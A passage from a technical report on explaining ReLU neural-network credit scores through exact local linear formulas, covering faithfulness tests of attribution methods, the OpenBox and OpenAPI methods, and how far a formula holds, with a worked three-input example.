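| The network's real gain | 0 | 1.5 | |

By this measure, the false claim that every year adds 0.3 scores much better than the exact coefficient. If the lender tests only the one-year change, the exact coefficient scores better, with an infidelity of 0 compared with 0.09 for the false claim. Both results are correct, because the coefficient describes the network near the applicant, while 0.3 is an average over the next five years. Which one scores better depends on the changes the lender chooses to test.

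Some changes also make poor tests because they produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data, such as a 20-year-old whose account is 30 years old. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness by two conditions. The attributions must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for inputs changed in that way. This seems the most useful definition for a lender, because the lender must then state which changes its explanation covers and how much error it will accept.

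Popular methods can do badly when researchers check them against real changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features. In the tests with a linear probe (a simple model that reads the features), SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects, but their signs did not predict the direction of the effects (correlation −0.05). The probe's own weights predicted direction better (0.41). Loan decisions are a very different application, but a reason with the wrong sign would be a serious error there too.

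### Adding up the score and giving sufficient reasons

Many explanations divide a score into shares instead of stating effects per unit. They are usually required to satisfy completeness, which means that the shares φᵢ add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the score at a reference point x′: Σφᵢ = s(x) − s(x′). Suppose an applicant scores −1 and the reference applicant 0.5, and that they differ in income and debts. The shares must then total −1.5. Assigning all of this to income, assigning all of it to debts, and assigning −4 to income and +2.5 to debts all satisfy completeness.

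*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some researchers use completeness to test faithfulness, and that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. Such a test can catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong reason. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a better condition by requiring that a check be able to refute the explanation. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) think the axioms researchers impose on attributions are often too restrictive. They instead build attributions up from the simplest functions, which gives them explicit formulas for deep ReLU networks.

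A notice with four short reasons lists selected features without their shares or effects. The selection is a sufficient reason in the strict sense if the values of those features fix the decision for all values of the other features within a stated range. Shanklin and colleagues describe two graded versions. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its prediction. The sufficiency score is p with all the features minus p with only the selected ones, and should be small. The comprehensiveness score is p with all the features minus p without the selected ones, and should be large.

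These two standards can give different results for the same notice. Imagine a lender that refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy and anyone with two missed payments. An applicant has both, and her notice mentions only the bankruptcy. That reason is sufficient, since the lender would have refused her for the bankruptcy alone. But removing it would not change the decision, because she would still have the missed payments. Shanklin and colleagues prove that an explanation can score well on any one of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity but poorly on another.

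*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "sufficiency" in a second sense, to mean that cases with the same explanation should get the same prediction. Applicants with accounts of five and eight years share the formula 0.5x − 3, but the network refuses the first and approves the second. To meet this requirement, the explanation would have to include the applicant's account age as well as the formula.

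### Which standard suits a credit decision

Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation should determine which standard applies, and they apply this idea to adverse action notices. They use a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that takes the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score, divides it among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. They argue that the reference applicant's score should be close to the approval line, because a notice explains why the applicant fell short of approval. One of the two methods in the official comments also compares applicants with people who barely passed.

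They are less sure what to do about factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together lower the score by 4 points, but neither lowers it alone. Missed payments lower it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure attributes 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would raise the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If a clerical error made the lender's figure for credit use wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

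Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in the bankruptcy case, where changing either factor alone makes no difference, so the notice would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender could run both calculations and have someone examine the applications where the results differ.

The choice is easier for the validation team, which wants to know what the network computes. Exactness throughout each region is the right standard for that purpose, and explanations of a ReLU network can meet it. The applicant needs correct predictions of the effects of changes large enough to reverse the decision, which exactness in her own region does not provide.

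### Deleting features and retraining

The team can test exactness by feeding inputs from a region to both the network and the formula and comparing the scores. A claim that certain features mattered most is harder to test. Researchers usually replace the top-ranked features with an average or another neutral value and measure how far the model's score or accuracy falls. But the altered inputs may look like nothing in the training data, so the model may fail because they are unfamiliar.

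Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took a network that classified ImageNet photographs with 76.68% accuracy and replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, and the first network had failed mainly because it wasn't trained on damaged pictures.

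ROAR (remove and retrain) tests a ranking of pixels by deleting the top-ranked ones from every training and test image, training new networks, and measuring their accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall steeply. On three photo datasets, three popular methods did no better than a random ranking: plain gradients, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network). Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better.

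Gradients did no better than chance, even though the gradient of a ReLU network's score is the list of coefficients in its local linear model and so is exactly right about small changes. But ROAR tests whether the pixels carry information that a newly trained network would need. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the explanation. They also warn about redundant features. If a loan file contains both annual income and monthly salary, deleting one and retraining will change little, even if the original network relied on it heavily.

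Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved ROAR results by blurring the importance maps, even though blurring cannot add information about the network. It improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a later variant of the test called ROAD. Blurring seems to help because it makes the test delete solid patches instead of scattered pixels. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy on bird photographs missing half their pixels at random, but only 28% on photographs missing one random rectangle of the same size. The columns in a loan file have no spatial arrangement to blur, so redundancy is probably the greater danger for lenders.

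### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs no deletions. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the explanations. An explanation that stays the same cannot be describing what the network learned. Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps convincingly trace the outline of a bird or a dog, yet they hardly changed as the weights were randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the explanations with those from properly trained networks, with similar results.

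Passing a test of whether explanations change with the network's weights proves little. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its output would change completely whenever the weights did, but it would explain nothing. Local linear coefficients are sums of products of weights, so they would probably pass whether or not they answer the applicant's question.

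Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that many test images contain a single object in the middle, and a random network may highlight that object because nothing else is there. They built tasks where the trained network had to attend to one object and ignore another, such as an espresso beside a baboon. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, and its maps pointed to the correct object.

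Results from 2026 also depend on how researchers compare the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that they did not depend on the weights. But the tenth of the image ranked most important in each map overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising a network's last three layers barely changed the ranking of pixels by a method called SplitLRP, with a correlation of about 1.00, but SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing work by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay misleadingly high because the structure of the input survives randomisation. A lender buying an explanation tool with a certificate that it "passes randomisation tests" would therefore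 need to know which measure the vendor used.

### Models with known answers

The remaining approach is to explain a model whose workings the researchers already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each performs one known operation. In one network, the weight of a numerical feature depends on a yes-or-no feature, as when salary counts differently for old and young borrowers. Other benchmarks train a network on data generated by a known rule, but Lee and colleagues point out that the network may not have learned that rule. Their benchmark avoids this problem and has exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. But a method that handles each simple operation correctly may still fail on a trained network that mixes hundreds of them.

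In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell dogs from cats, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. These networks came to use the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar pictures to 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals. Other networks were trained on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals, or absent. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all of the networks. Whether the watermark was present explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance they gave that area, and the type of training explained at most 3%.

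For two of the three types of network, an auditor would be wrong to conclude from a highlighted watermark that the network had learned to use it as a shortcut. But the highlights may still have been accurate, because watermarks affected the scores even of networks that had never seen one before. Those networks had an AUC of 0.85 instead of 0.90 when watermarks appeared on the pictures where they were more common on dogs. The attributions could therefore be right that the watermark changed the score without being evidence that the network had learned to associate it with dogs. Even with a planted shortcut, researchers have to decide what an explanation is meant to show before they can judge it wrong.

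A lender with a ReLU network can find the true effects of small changes to an applicant's inputs from the coefficients of her local linear model. It can then check the effects that any other tool claims against those coefficients.

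## Computing the exact local linear model

To find the coefficients for one applicant, a lender runs the network on the applicant's inputs, notes which hidden units are on, and multiplies out the weights into and out of those units. With only four hidden units, the calculation fits on a page.

### A credit network with three inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income (x₁), credit utilisation (x₂), which is the share of their available credit that they are using, and the length of their credit history (x₃). It standardises each feature by subtracting the average among past applicants and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. An income of 0.4 is therefore 0.4 standard deviations above average. The network has two hidden layers of two units each:

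- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₃)
- g₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂)
- g₂ = max(0, h₂ − 1)
- score = 2g₁ − 3g₂ − 1

An applicant with the values (0.4, 1.0, −0.5) earns slightly more than average, uses far more of her credit than most people, and has a rather short credit history.

| Unit | Weighted sum | Value for this applicant | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ − x₂ + 1 | 0.4 | on | 0.4 |
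| h₂ | x₂ − x₃ | 1.5 | on | 1.5 |
| g₁ | h₁ − h₂ | −1.1 | off | 0 |
| g₂ | h₂ − 1 | 0.5 | on | 0.5 |

Her score is 2 × 0 − 3 × 0.5 − 1 = −2.5, which gives a repayment probability of about 0.08, so the lender refuses her. Her activation pattern, layer by layer, is (1, 1; 0, 1).

We get her formula by replacing every unit that is on with its weighted sum and every unit that is off with zero. So g₁ becomes 0, g₂ becomes h₂ − 1, and h₂ becomes x₂ − x₃. The score is then −3(x₂ − x₃ − 1) − 1, which simplifies to −3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2. Substituting her values gives −3 − 1.5 + 2 = −2.5, as before.

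The coefficient of income is exactly zero. Income enters the network only through h₁, and h₁ feeds only g₁, which is off. A slightly higher income would change the output of h₁ but leave her score at −2.5. The network does use income for some other applicants. One with the same short history but average income and utilisation has the pattern (1, 1; 1, 0) and the formula 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ + 1, so his income affects his score. His score is exactly 0, just enough for approval.

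For some applicants, the formula contains no features. With the values (−1, 0.5, 0), both units in the second layer are off, so small changes to the values leave the score at −1. Sudjianto and colleagues call an activation pattern trivial if every unit in some layer is off, because the network's output is then constant throughout the region. The applicant with the two-year-old bank account also had a trivial pattern.

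### The same calculation with matrices

Substituting by hand would take too long for a network with hundreds of units, but a computer can do the same thing by multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Let W₁ contain the weights of the first hidden layer, with one row for each unit, and let b₁ contain the biases. W₂ and b₂ do the same for the second layer, and w₃ and b₃ for the score. In the example, with semicolons between rows:

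- W₁ = [1, −1, 0; 0, 1, −1] and b₁ = (1, 0)
- W₂ = [1, −1; 0, 1] and b₂ = (0, −1)
- w₃ = (2, −3) and b₃ = −1

Sudjianto and colleagues write each layer's part of the activation pattern as a diagonal matrix D, which has the pattern's ones and zeros along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a layer's weighted sums by D keeps the sums of the units that are on and sets the others to zero. ReLU does exactly this to the applicant's numbers, so D can take its place:

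- h = D₁(W₁x + b₁)
- g = D₂(W₂h + b₂)
- s = w₃g + b₃

Substituting the first line into the second, and the second into the third, gives

s = (w₃D₂W₂D₁W₁)x + (w₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + w₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

The first bracket contains the coefficients and the second is the intercept. Sudjianto and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of hidden layers. Each extra layer adds one D and one W to the product, and one bias term to the intercept.

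For the refused applicant, D₁ has the diagonal (1, 1) and D₂ has (0, 1). Working from the left, w₃D₂ is (0, −3). Multiplying by W₂ gives (0, −3) again, multiplying by D₁ changes nothing, and multiplying by W₁ gives (0, −3, 3). The three terms of the intercept, 0, 3 and −1, add up to 2. These weights and this intercept match the formula found by hand.

Kim and colleagues use local linear models to investigate whether biased labels in the training data affected a prediction, but the formula they print omits the network's bias terms, and therefore the intercept. Without the intercept, the refused applicant's score would be −4.5 instead of −2.5, and the probability of repayment would be about 1% instead of 8%. The omission doesn't affect a comparison of coefficients, but a lender that wants to show how the score was calculated needs the whole formula.

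The same products also define the activation region. As long as the units before it keep their states, each unit's weighted sum is itself a linear formula in the applicant's features. Her pattern therefore amounts to four conditions:

- h₁ is on: x₁ − x₂ + 1 > 0
- h₂ is on: x₂ − x₃ > 0
- g₁ is off: x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 1 ≤ 0
- g₂ is on: x₂ − x₃ − 1 > 0

The formula −3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2 applies to anyone who meets all four conditions. The second condition, x₂ − x₃ > 0, is redundant because another condition requires x₂ − x₃ > 1, so the region has three faces.

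An input lies on a boundary between regions when some unit's weighted sum is exactly zero. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives such units a third state, neither on nor off. Boundaries take up no volume, so an applicant with continuously varying features will almost never be on one, but a lender can easily pick an input that is. In the example, the perfectly average applicant, (0, 0, 0), has a weighted sum of zero at h₂. If h₂ counts as off, the formula is 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, and if it counts as on, the formula is 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ + 1. Both give a score of 1. Their coefficients for utilisation (x₂) differ because raising utilisation turns h₂ on and lowers the score by 4 points per standard deviation, while lowering utilisation leaves h₂ off and raises the score by only 2. The neural network library PyTorch treats a unit at exactly zero as off, so it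 would report only the smaller effect.

### The coefficients are the gradient of the score

The coefficients of the local linear model are also the gradient of the network's score, which is how fast the score changes with each input. Libraries such as PyTorch already compute gradients to train networks, and can compute this one with one extra instruction. The intercept is the score minus the sum of each coefficient times its feature's value. For the refused applicant, this is −2.5 − (−4.5) = 2.

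Researchers used gradients to explain predictions before anyone computed local linear models for this purpose. The local linear model adds the intercept, which turns the gradient's list of rates into a formula for the score, and the region in which that formula holds. If the lender knows the region, it can rely on a coefficient of −3 as long as all the region's conditions hold.

The lender has to take the gradient of the score, not of the probability. The gradient of the probability equals the coefficients multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.07 for this applicant. Using it would put the effect of utilisation at −0.21 instead of −3, and two people in the same region would get different effects because their probabilities differ.

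If the lender obtains the intercept by subtraction, the formula will match the network's score for this applicant even when the coefficients are wrong, so the lender should also test a second input from the same region. If utilisation rises from 1.0 to 1.1, the network's score falls to −2.8. The correct formula also gives −2.8, but one with the wrong coefficients gives about −2.52.

The coefficients also need converting to the features' original units before anyone outside the lender can use them. If one standard deviation of utilisation is 30 percentage points, then −3 per standard deviation is −0.1 per percentage point. The formula stays exact because standardising only shifts and rescales a feature. If the lender instead feeds the network the logarithm of income, the formula is linear in the logarithm, and the effect of an extra $1,000 depends on how much the applicant already earns.

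### OpenBox

OpenBox, the method from Chu and colleagues, extends this calculation from one applicant to everyone in a dataset:

1. Start with an empty list of formulas.
2. Run the network on a training record and note its activation pattern.
3. If the pattern is new, compute its formula and the conditions that define its region, and add both to the list.
4. Repeat for every record.
5. When a later applicant has a pattern that is not on the list, add it then.

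Chu and colleagues also remove redundant conditions, like the second one in the example. They use the formula to explain an input's score and the remaining conditions to explain why the input belongs to its region.

Suppose the network has d inputs, hidden layers of m and n units, and one output. Finding an activation pattern takes dm + mn multiplications, and computing the linear formula for a new pattern, along with the region where it holds, takes (mn + n)(d + 1). For a credit network with 20 inputs and two layers of 100 units, these counts are 12,000 and 212,100. Even if each of 1,000 borrowers had a different pattern, the total would be about 224 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in roughly a second.

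A lender that only wants one applicant's coefficients can compute them with less computation by multiplying from the output end, as in the worked example. Every intermediate result is then a single row of numbers, and the calculation takes about 12,000 multiplications. OpenBox works from the input end because describing the region's boundaries requires a formula for every hidden unit.

OpenBox visits only the regions of a network that contain data. Barua and colleagues mistakenly criticise it for trying to extract every region, which quickly becomes impractical as networks grow and is infeasible for most of them. For a single input, OpenBox uses the same algebra as Re3, the method they propose instead.

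Chu and colleagues used clothing pictures from the public Fashion-MNIST collection to train one network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers. Each network had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two outputs, and was trained on 8,000 pictures. LIME was too slow to explain all 6,000 test pictures for each pair within a day, so they compared the two methods on random samples of 600.

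OpenBox's formulas gave the same probability as the network for every picture. The algebra guarantees this match, so the result tests the software more than the idea. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags, and greatly for coats and pullovers, where the network's decision boundary was more complicated. Some of LIME's predicted probabilities were below 0 or above 1, which can happen because LIME fits a linear formula directly to the probabilities. LIME's result is more informative than OpenBox's because the size of its errors wasn't guaranteed in advance.

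In a second experiment, Chu and colleagues blanked out the pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how much the network's prediction changed. For both pairs of clothing, the average change was larger with OpenBox's pixels than with LIME's. This test used a variant of the network trained to have few nonzero weights and no negative ones. Blanking pixels can move a picture into another region, so this experiment supports OpenBox's ranking less directly than the first supports its formulas.

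These networks had only ten hidden units, and so at most 1,024 activation patterns, which helps explain why about half of the pictures shared their nearest neighbour's coefficients. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 40 units on data from the credit-scoring company FICO and found 7,423 different formulas among roughly 7,900 training records. In a network like that, two similar borrowers would seldom have identical explanations.

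### Which layers keep the formula exact

Practical networks often contain more than plain ReLU layers. The calculation still works if every component is linear once the input has determined which of its pieces applies. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, cover most of the common components, and Chu and colleagues include maxout:

| Component | What it does | How it enters the formula |
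|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | Multiplies negative sums by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of zero | D contains 1 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0 |
| Maxout and max pooling | Pass on the largest of several values | A matrix picks out the value that is largest for this input |
| Convolution | Applies the same few weights at every position in an image | A large weight matrix with many repeated entries |
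| Batch normalisation | Shifts and rescales values using averages from training | One more set of weights and biases |
| Residual connection | Adds a block's input to its output | The sum of two linear formulas |

During training, batch normalisation uses the averages of the records being processed together, so one applicant's score depends on the others in her batch. After training, the software should switch to fixed averages. If a lender computes explanations without making this switch, the coefficients will be those of a slightly different network from the one that refused the applicant.

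The result does not hold for networks with smooth activation functions in their hidden layers. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that older networks often use there, has a slope that changes continuously, so no region has a single linear formula. The gradient still exists, but the linear model it gives is exact only at the point where it is computed. Kim and colleagues suggest approximating such units by treating them as on above some threshold and off below it. A sigmoid that converts the final score into a probability is not a problem, because the linear formula describes the score.

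The result also fails when a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If one layer computes x₁ + 1, another computes x₂, and the network multiplies them, the effect of income (x₁) equals utilisation (x₂), so it changes whenever utilisation does. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) shows that multiplying two ReLU layers gives a formula containing products of features instead of a linear one. This analysis is aimed at the long short-term memory network, which processes sequences such as a customer's monthly transactions. The standard version of that network also uses smooth curves, so even the formula with products would not be exact. For the same reason, the method does not work on most language models, which use attention, as TabPFN-3 does.

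Villani and McBurney extend the exact result to graph networks, which score records together with the records linked to them. For example, a lender might link borrowers who guarantee each other's loans. Each layer uses trained weights to mix the features within each record and a fixed table of links to mix the records with one another. Villani and McBurney show that the two steps together are equivalent to multiplying a single list of all the records' features by one large matrix, so the same derivation applies. They treat convolutional and recurrent networks as special cases.

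A borrower's formula then contains a coefficient for each of her own features and each feature of the people linked to her. It could show that her guarantor's high utilisation lowered her score by 0.8 points, but not what would happen if she found another guarantor, because the derivation holds the table of links fixed. Telling her about the guarantor's finances may also raise privacy problems that an ordinary explanation does not.

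### When only the outputs are available

If a vendor withholds the weights of a piecewise linear model, the bank can still recover the exact coefficients from the predictions it gets through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called OpenAPI.

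A formula with d features has d + 1 unknowns: d coefficients and an intercept. Each prediction provides one equation, once the bank has converted the probability back into log-odds. In principle, the bank can solve for the unknowns using the predictions for the applicant and d slightly altered copies of her. But if one of the copies falls in another region, the equations will still have a solution, and the bank won't be able to tell that it is wrong.

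OpenAPI guards against this by adding one more altered copy, which gives d + 2 equations for d + 1 unknowns. The equations have a common solution if all the points share a formula. Otherwise, because the points are chosen at random, the probability of a common solution is zero. If the equations conflict, OpenAPI halves the range of the alterations and tries again.

The account-age network needs three points, two to find its coefficient and intercept and a third to check them. Suppose an applicant has a five-year-old account and a score of −0.5, and the first two copies have accounts of 3.5 and 6 years, with scores of −1 and 0. The line through the scores at five and six years rises by 0.5 per year and predicts −1.25 at 3.5 years. The actual score there is −1, so the equations conflict. This happens because the 3.5-year copy is on the other side of the bend at four years. After halving the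 range, OpenAPI might draw accounts of 4.4 and 5.8 years, with scores of −0.8 and −0.1. All three points now lie on the line 0.5x − 3, which is the correct formula. Without the third point, the bank might have used only the accounts of 3.5 and 5 years and concluded that each year adds 0.33 to the score.

Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, using networks with 484 hidden units. They computed the true coefficients with OpenBox, so OpenBox is practical for networks much larger than those in its own experiments. OpenAPI recovered the coefficients in an average of 10 or 11 rounds, and always in fewer than 20. Each round takes 785 new predictions for a picture with 784 pixels, so a typical picture takes around 8,000. A credit model with 20 features would need only 21 predictions per round, which is manageable unless the vendor charges for each one.

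They also compared OpenAPI with versions of LIME that work with log-odds and sample very close to the input, as OpenAPI does. One version used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and it produced a nearly constant formula and large errors when the samples were very close together. Ordinary regression did much better. But no fixed sampling distance suited every model and picture. At a distance of 0.0001, one of the other methods still had samples in the wrong region for up to 1% of pictures, while at much smaller distances rounding errors spoiled the calculation. OpenAPI avoids choosing a distance in advance by halving the range until the equations agree.

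OpenAPI has trouble with probabilities very close to 0 or 1, because the computer cannot store the tiny differences between them accurately. A worse problem arises if the vendor rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Once the alterations are small enough, every copy gets the same rounded probability, the equations agree perfectly, and the method calculates that no feature has any effect. The method needs probabilities, so it cannot be used if the vendor returns only "approve" or "refuse".

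Credit data also contain features that cannot change by a small amount, such as whether the applicant owns her home. If the vendor accepts only yes or no for such a feature, the bank can't compute its coefficient this way, although it can request a prediction for each answer and compare the two. OpenAPI doesn't find the boundaries of the region, so the bank learns the formula but not the range of inputs over which it holds.

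### Software

Sudjianto and colleagues released Aletheia, a Python package that finds the activation patterns in a dataset and computes the formula for each. NVIDIA's *Interpretability for Deep Learning Models* (2021), a summary of a conference talk from Wells Fargo and Hong Kong University, lists versions for the machine learning libraries scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Aletheia's code last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

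Most of its functions are also in PiML, a broader Python toolbox for interpretable models. According to the documentation page *ReLU Neural Network*, PiML trains a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each by default. For a given person, it plots each coefficient and the coefficient multiplied by that person's value for the feature. It can show these in the original units instead of standardised ones, so the lender doesn't have to convert them.

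AffineLens, a newer tool, searches for every region within input ranges that the user sets, including regions that contain no training data, and returns an example input from each. A validation team could use it on a small network to look for implausible formulas that applied to no past applicant. Re3 comes with a toolkit for NumPy and PyTorch, and Barua and colleagues designed it for developers who want to follow one input through the network unit by unit. They tested it on fully connected networks with 8 to 28 hidden units.

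A lender that only needs the formula for each refused applicant may not need any of these packages. In PyTorch, computing the score, its gradient and the intercept takes a few lines of code, and recording the activation pattern takes a few more. If the lender writes this code itself, it does not have to depend on a research package that may stop working with newer versions of PyTorch. It should save the pattern, the formula and the exact version of the network when it makes the decision, because retraining changes the weights and an applicant may ask for the reasons weeks later.

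## Checking how far the local model holds

The refused applicant's formula, −3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2, gives her exact score, and it stays exact if her inputs change slightly. If she plans to pay down her credit cards and reapply, she needs to know how much her inputs can change before the formula no longer applies. The lender can calculate this from the conditions that define her activation region.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

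Each condition involves one hidden unit's weighted sum, w·x + c, where w is a list of coefficients and c is a constant. The condition cuts the space of applicants along the plane where this sum is zero and keeps one side. Her activation region is what remains after all the cuts. The region is convex, so if two applicants share a pattern, everyone on the straight line between them shares it too.

The distance from the applicant to a unit's plane is |w·x + c| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. For example, the weighted sum of g₁ is x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 1, which equals −1.1 for her. Moving her a distance of 1 in the steepest direction changes the sum by √(1 + 4 + 1) = 2.449, so the sum reaches zero at a distance of 1.1 / 2.449 = 0.449.

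| Unit | Weighted sum in her region | Value | ‖w‖ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ − x₂ + 1 | 0.4 | 1.414 | 0.283 |
| h₂ | x₂ − x₃ | 1.5 | 1.414 | 1.061 |
| g₁ | x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 1 | −1.1 | 2.449 | 0.449 |
| g₂ | x₂ − x₃ − 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 0.354 |

The distances are in standard deviations, because the lender standardised the features. Each is measured to the nearest point on the whole plane, which may not be on the boundary of her region. She can't reach the plane of h₂, for example, without first crossing that of g₂. The smallest distance always leads to the region's boundary, because she crosses no other plane first. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that this distance is the radius of the largest ball around an input that fits inside the activation region.

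They also give a fast way to find the coefficients of every hidden unit at once. The lender freezes the applicant's activation pattern, so that each unit that is on outputs its weighted sum, even if the sum is negative, and each unit that is off outputs zero. It then runs the frozen network on an input of all zeros and on one input per feature, with a 1 for that feature and zeros elsewhere. In the example, the weighted sum of g₁ is 1 for (0, 0, 0) and −1 for (0, 1, 0), so its coefficient for utilisation is −1 − 1 = −2. A network with 20 features needs only 21 runs, which the computer can do in parallel.

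### When a new pattern leaves the formula unchanged

The nearest plane belongs to h₁, at a distance of 0.283. If the applicant crosses it, h₁ switches off and her activation pattern changes. But h₁ feeds only g₁, which is already off and stays off, so her formula remains the same. The formula first changes at the plane of g₂, at a distance of 0.354. Beyond that plane, g₂ is off too and the score is a constant −1.

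Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, complain that researchers often confuse activation regions with linear regions. The boundaries of a linear region are the places where the gradient of the network's output jumps, whatever the units are doing. A linear region consists of one or more activation regions. The four hidden units of the credit network could in principle have 16 patterns. Eight of them occur, and they produce five formulas:

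| Units that are on | Score |
|---|---|
| none; h₂ only; or h₁ and h₂ | −1 |
| h₁ and g₁ | 2x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 |
| h₁, h₂ and g₁ | 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ + 1 |
| h₂ and g₂, with or without h₁ | −3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2 |
| all four | 2x₁ − 7x₂ + 5x₃ + 4 |

The applicant's linear region is defined by only two conditions, x₂ − x₃ > 1 and x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + 1 ≤ 0. When only one feature changes, the formula holds as long as her income is at most 1.5 (it is now 0.4), her utilisation stays above 0.5 (now 1.0), and her credit history stays below 0 (now −0.5). These ranges are more useful to her than the figure of 0.354, which is the size of the smallest combined change that reaches the region's boundary: utilisation falling by 0.25 while the history lengthens by 0.25. If one standard deviation of utilisation is 30 percentage points, the formula holds until she has reduced utilisation by 15 points, but only until 7.5 points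 if her history also lengthens by 0.25.

Published counts of regions depend on how the researchers defined a region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions across 22 papers, and some papers gave one definition but proved results about another. Their example network, with two inputs and six hidden units, has seven activation regions, two of which are only lines, but three linear regions.

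The credit network exaggerates this difference because the weight from h₁ to g₂ is exactly zero, which is rare in a trained network. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) shows that if the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, a unit can switch without changing the formula only where every unit in some later layer is off. To see whether this also holds after training, Özkan and Hirsch used 569 records of breast tumours, each with 30 measurements, and counted the switches and the changes of slope along straight lines between pairs of points. The two counts agreed in 159,094 of 159,100 cases. In the other six, the slope changed by about a billionth of its size, too little for the test to detect.

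For most trained networks, then, the distance to the nearest switch is also the distance to the nearest change of formula. But that change may be too small to matter, so a lender that reports only the distance may make an explanation look more fragile than it is. The lender should also calculate how much the coefficients change at the boundary.

### How many regions trained networks use

For five networks, Sudjianto and colleagues counted the activation regions that contained at least one training record. The right column gives the share of those regions that held a single record or, in the yes-or-no tasks, only records with the same outcome.

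| Data | Features | Hidden units | Training records | Regions | Single record or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial wave | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | not reported |
| Artificial circles | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO home-equity loans | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home loans at a bank | 55 | 10 | about 6,600 | 62 | 23% |

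At least 6,900 of the FICO network's regions must have held exactly one borrower, so nearly nine in ten borrowers had a formula that applied to nobody else in the data. The home-loan network was far smaller, with two layers of five units, and its largest region held 2,303 loans, about a third of the total. Network size probably explains most of this difference, though the datasets also differ.

These numbers are evidence against the claim that similar applicants get the same explanation, and the explanations may not even be similar. Suppose two applicants to the lender with the three-input network both have an income of 0.4 and a credit history of −0.5, but one has a utilisation of 0.52 and the other 0.48, a difference of about one percentage point. Their scores are −1.06 and −1. The first applicant's formula has coefficients of −3 for utilisation and 3 for credit history, while the second's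 are all zero.

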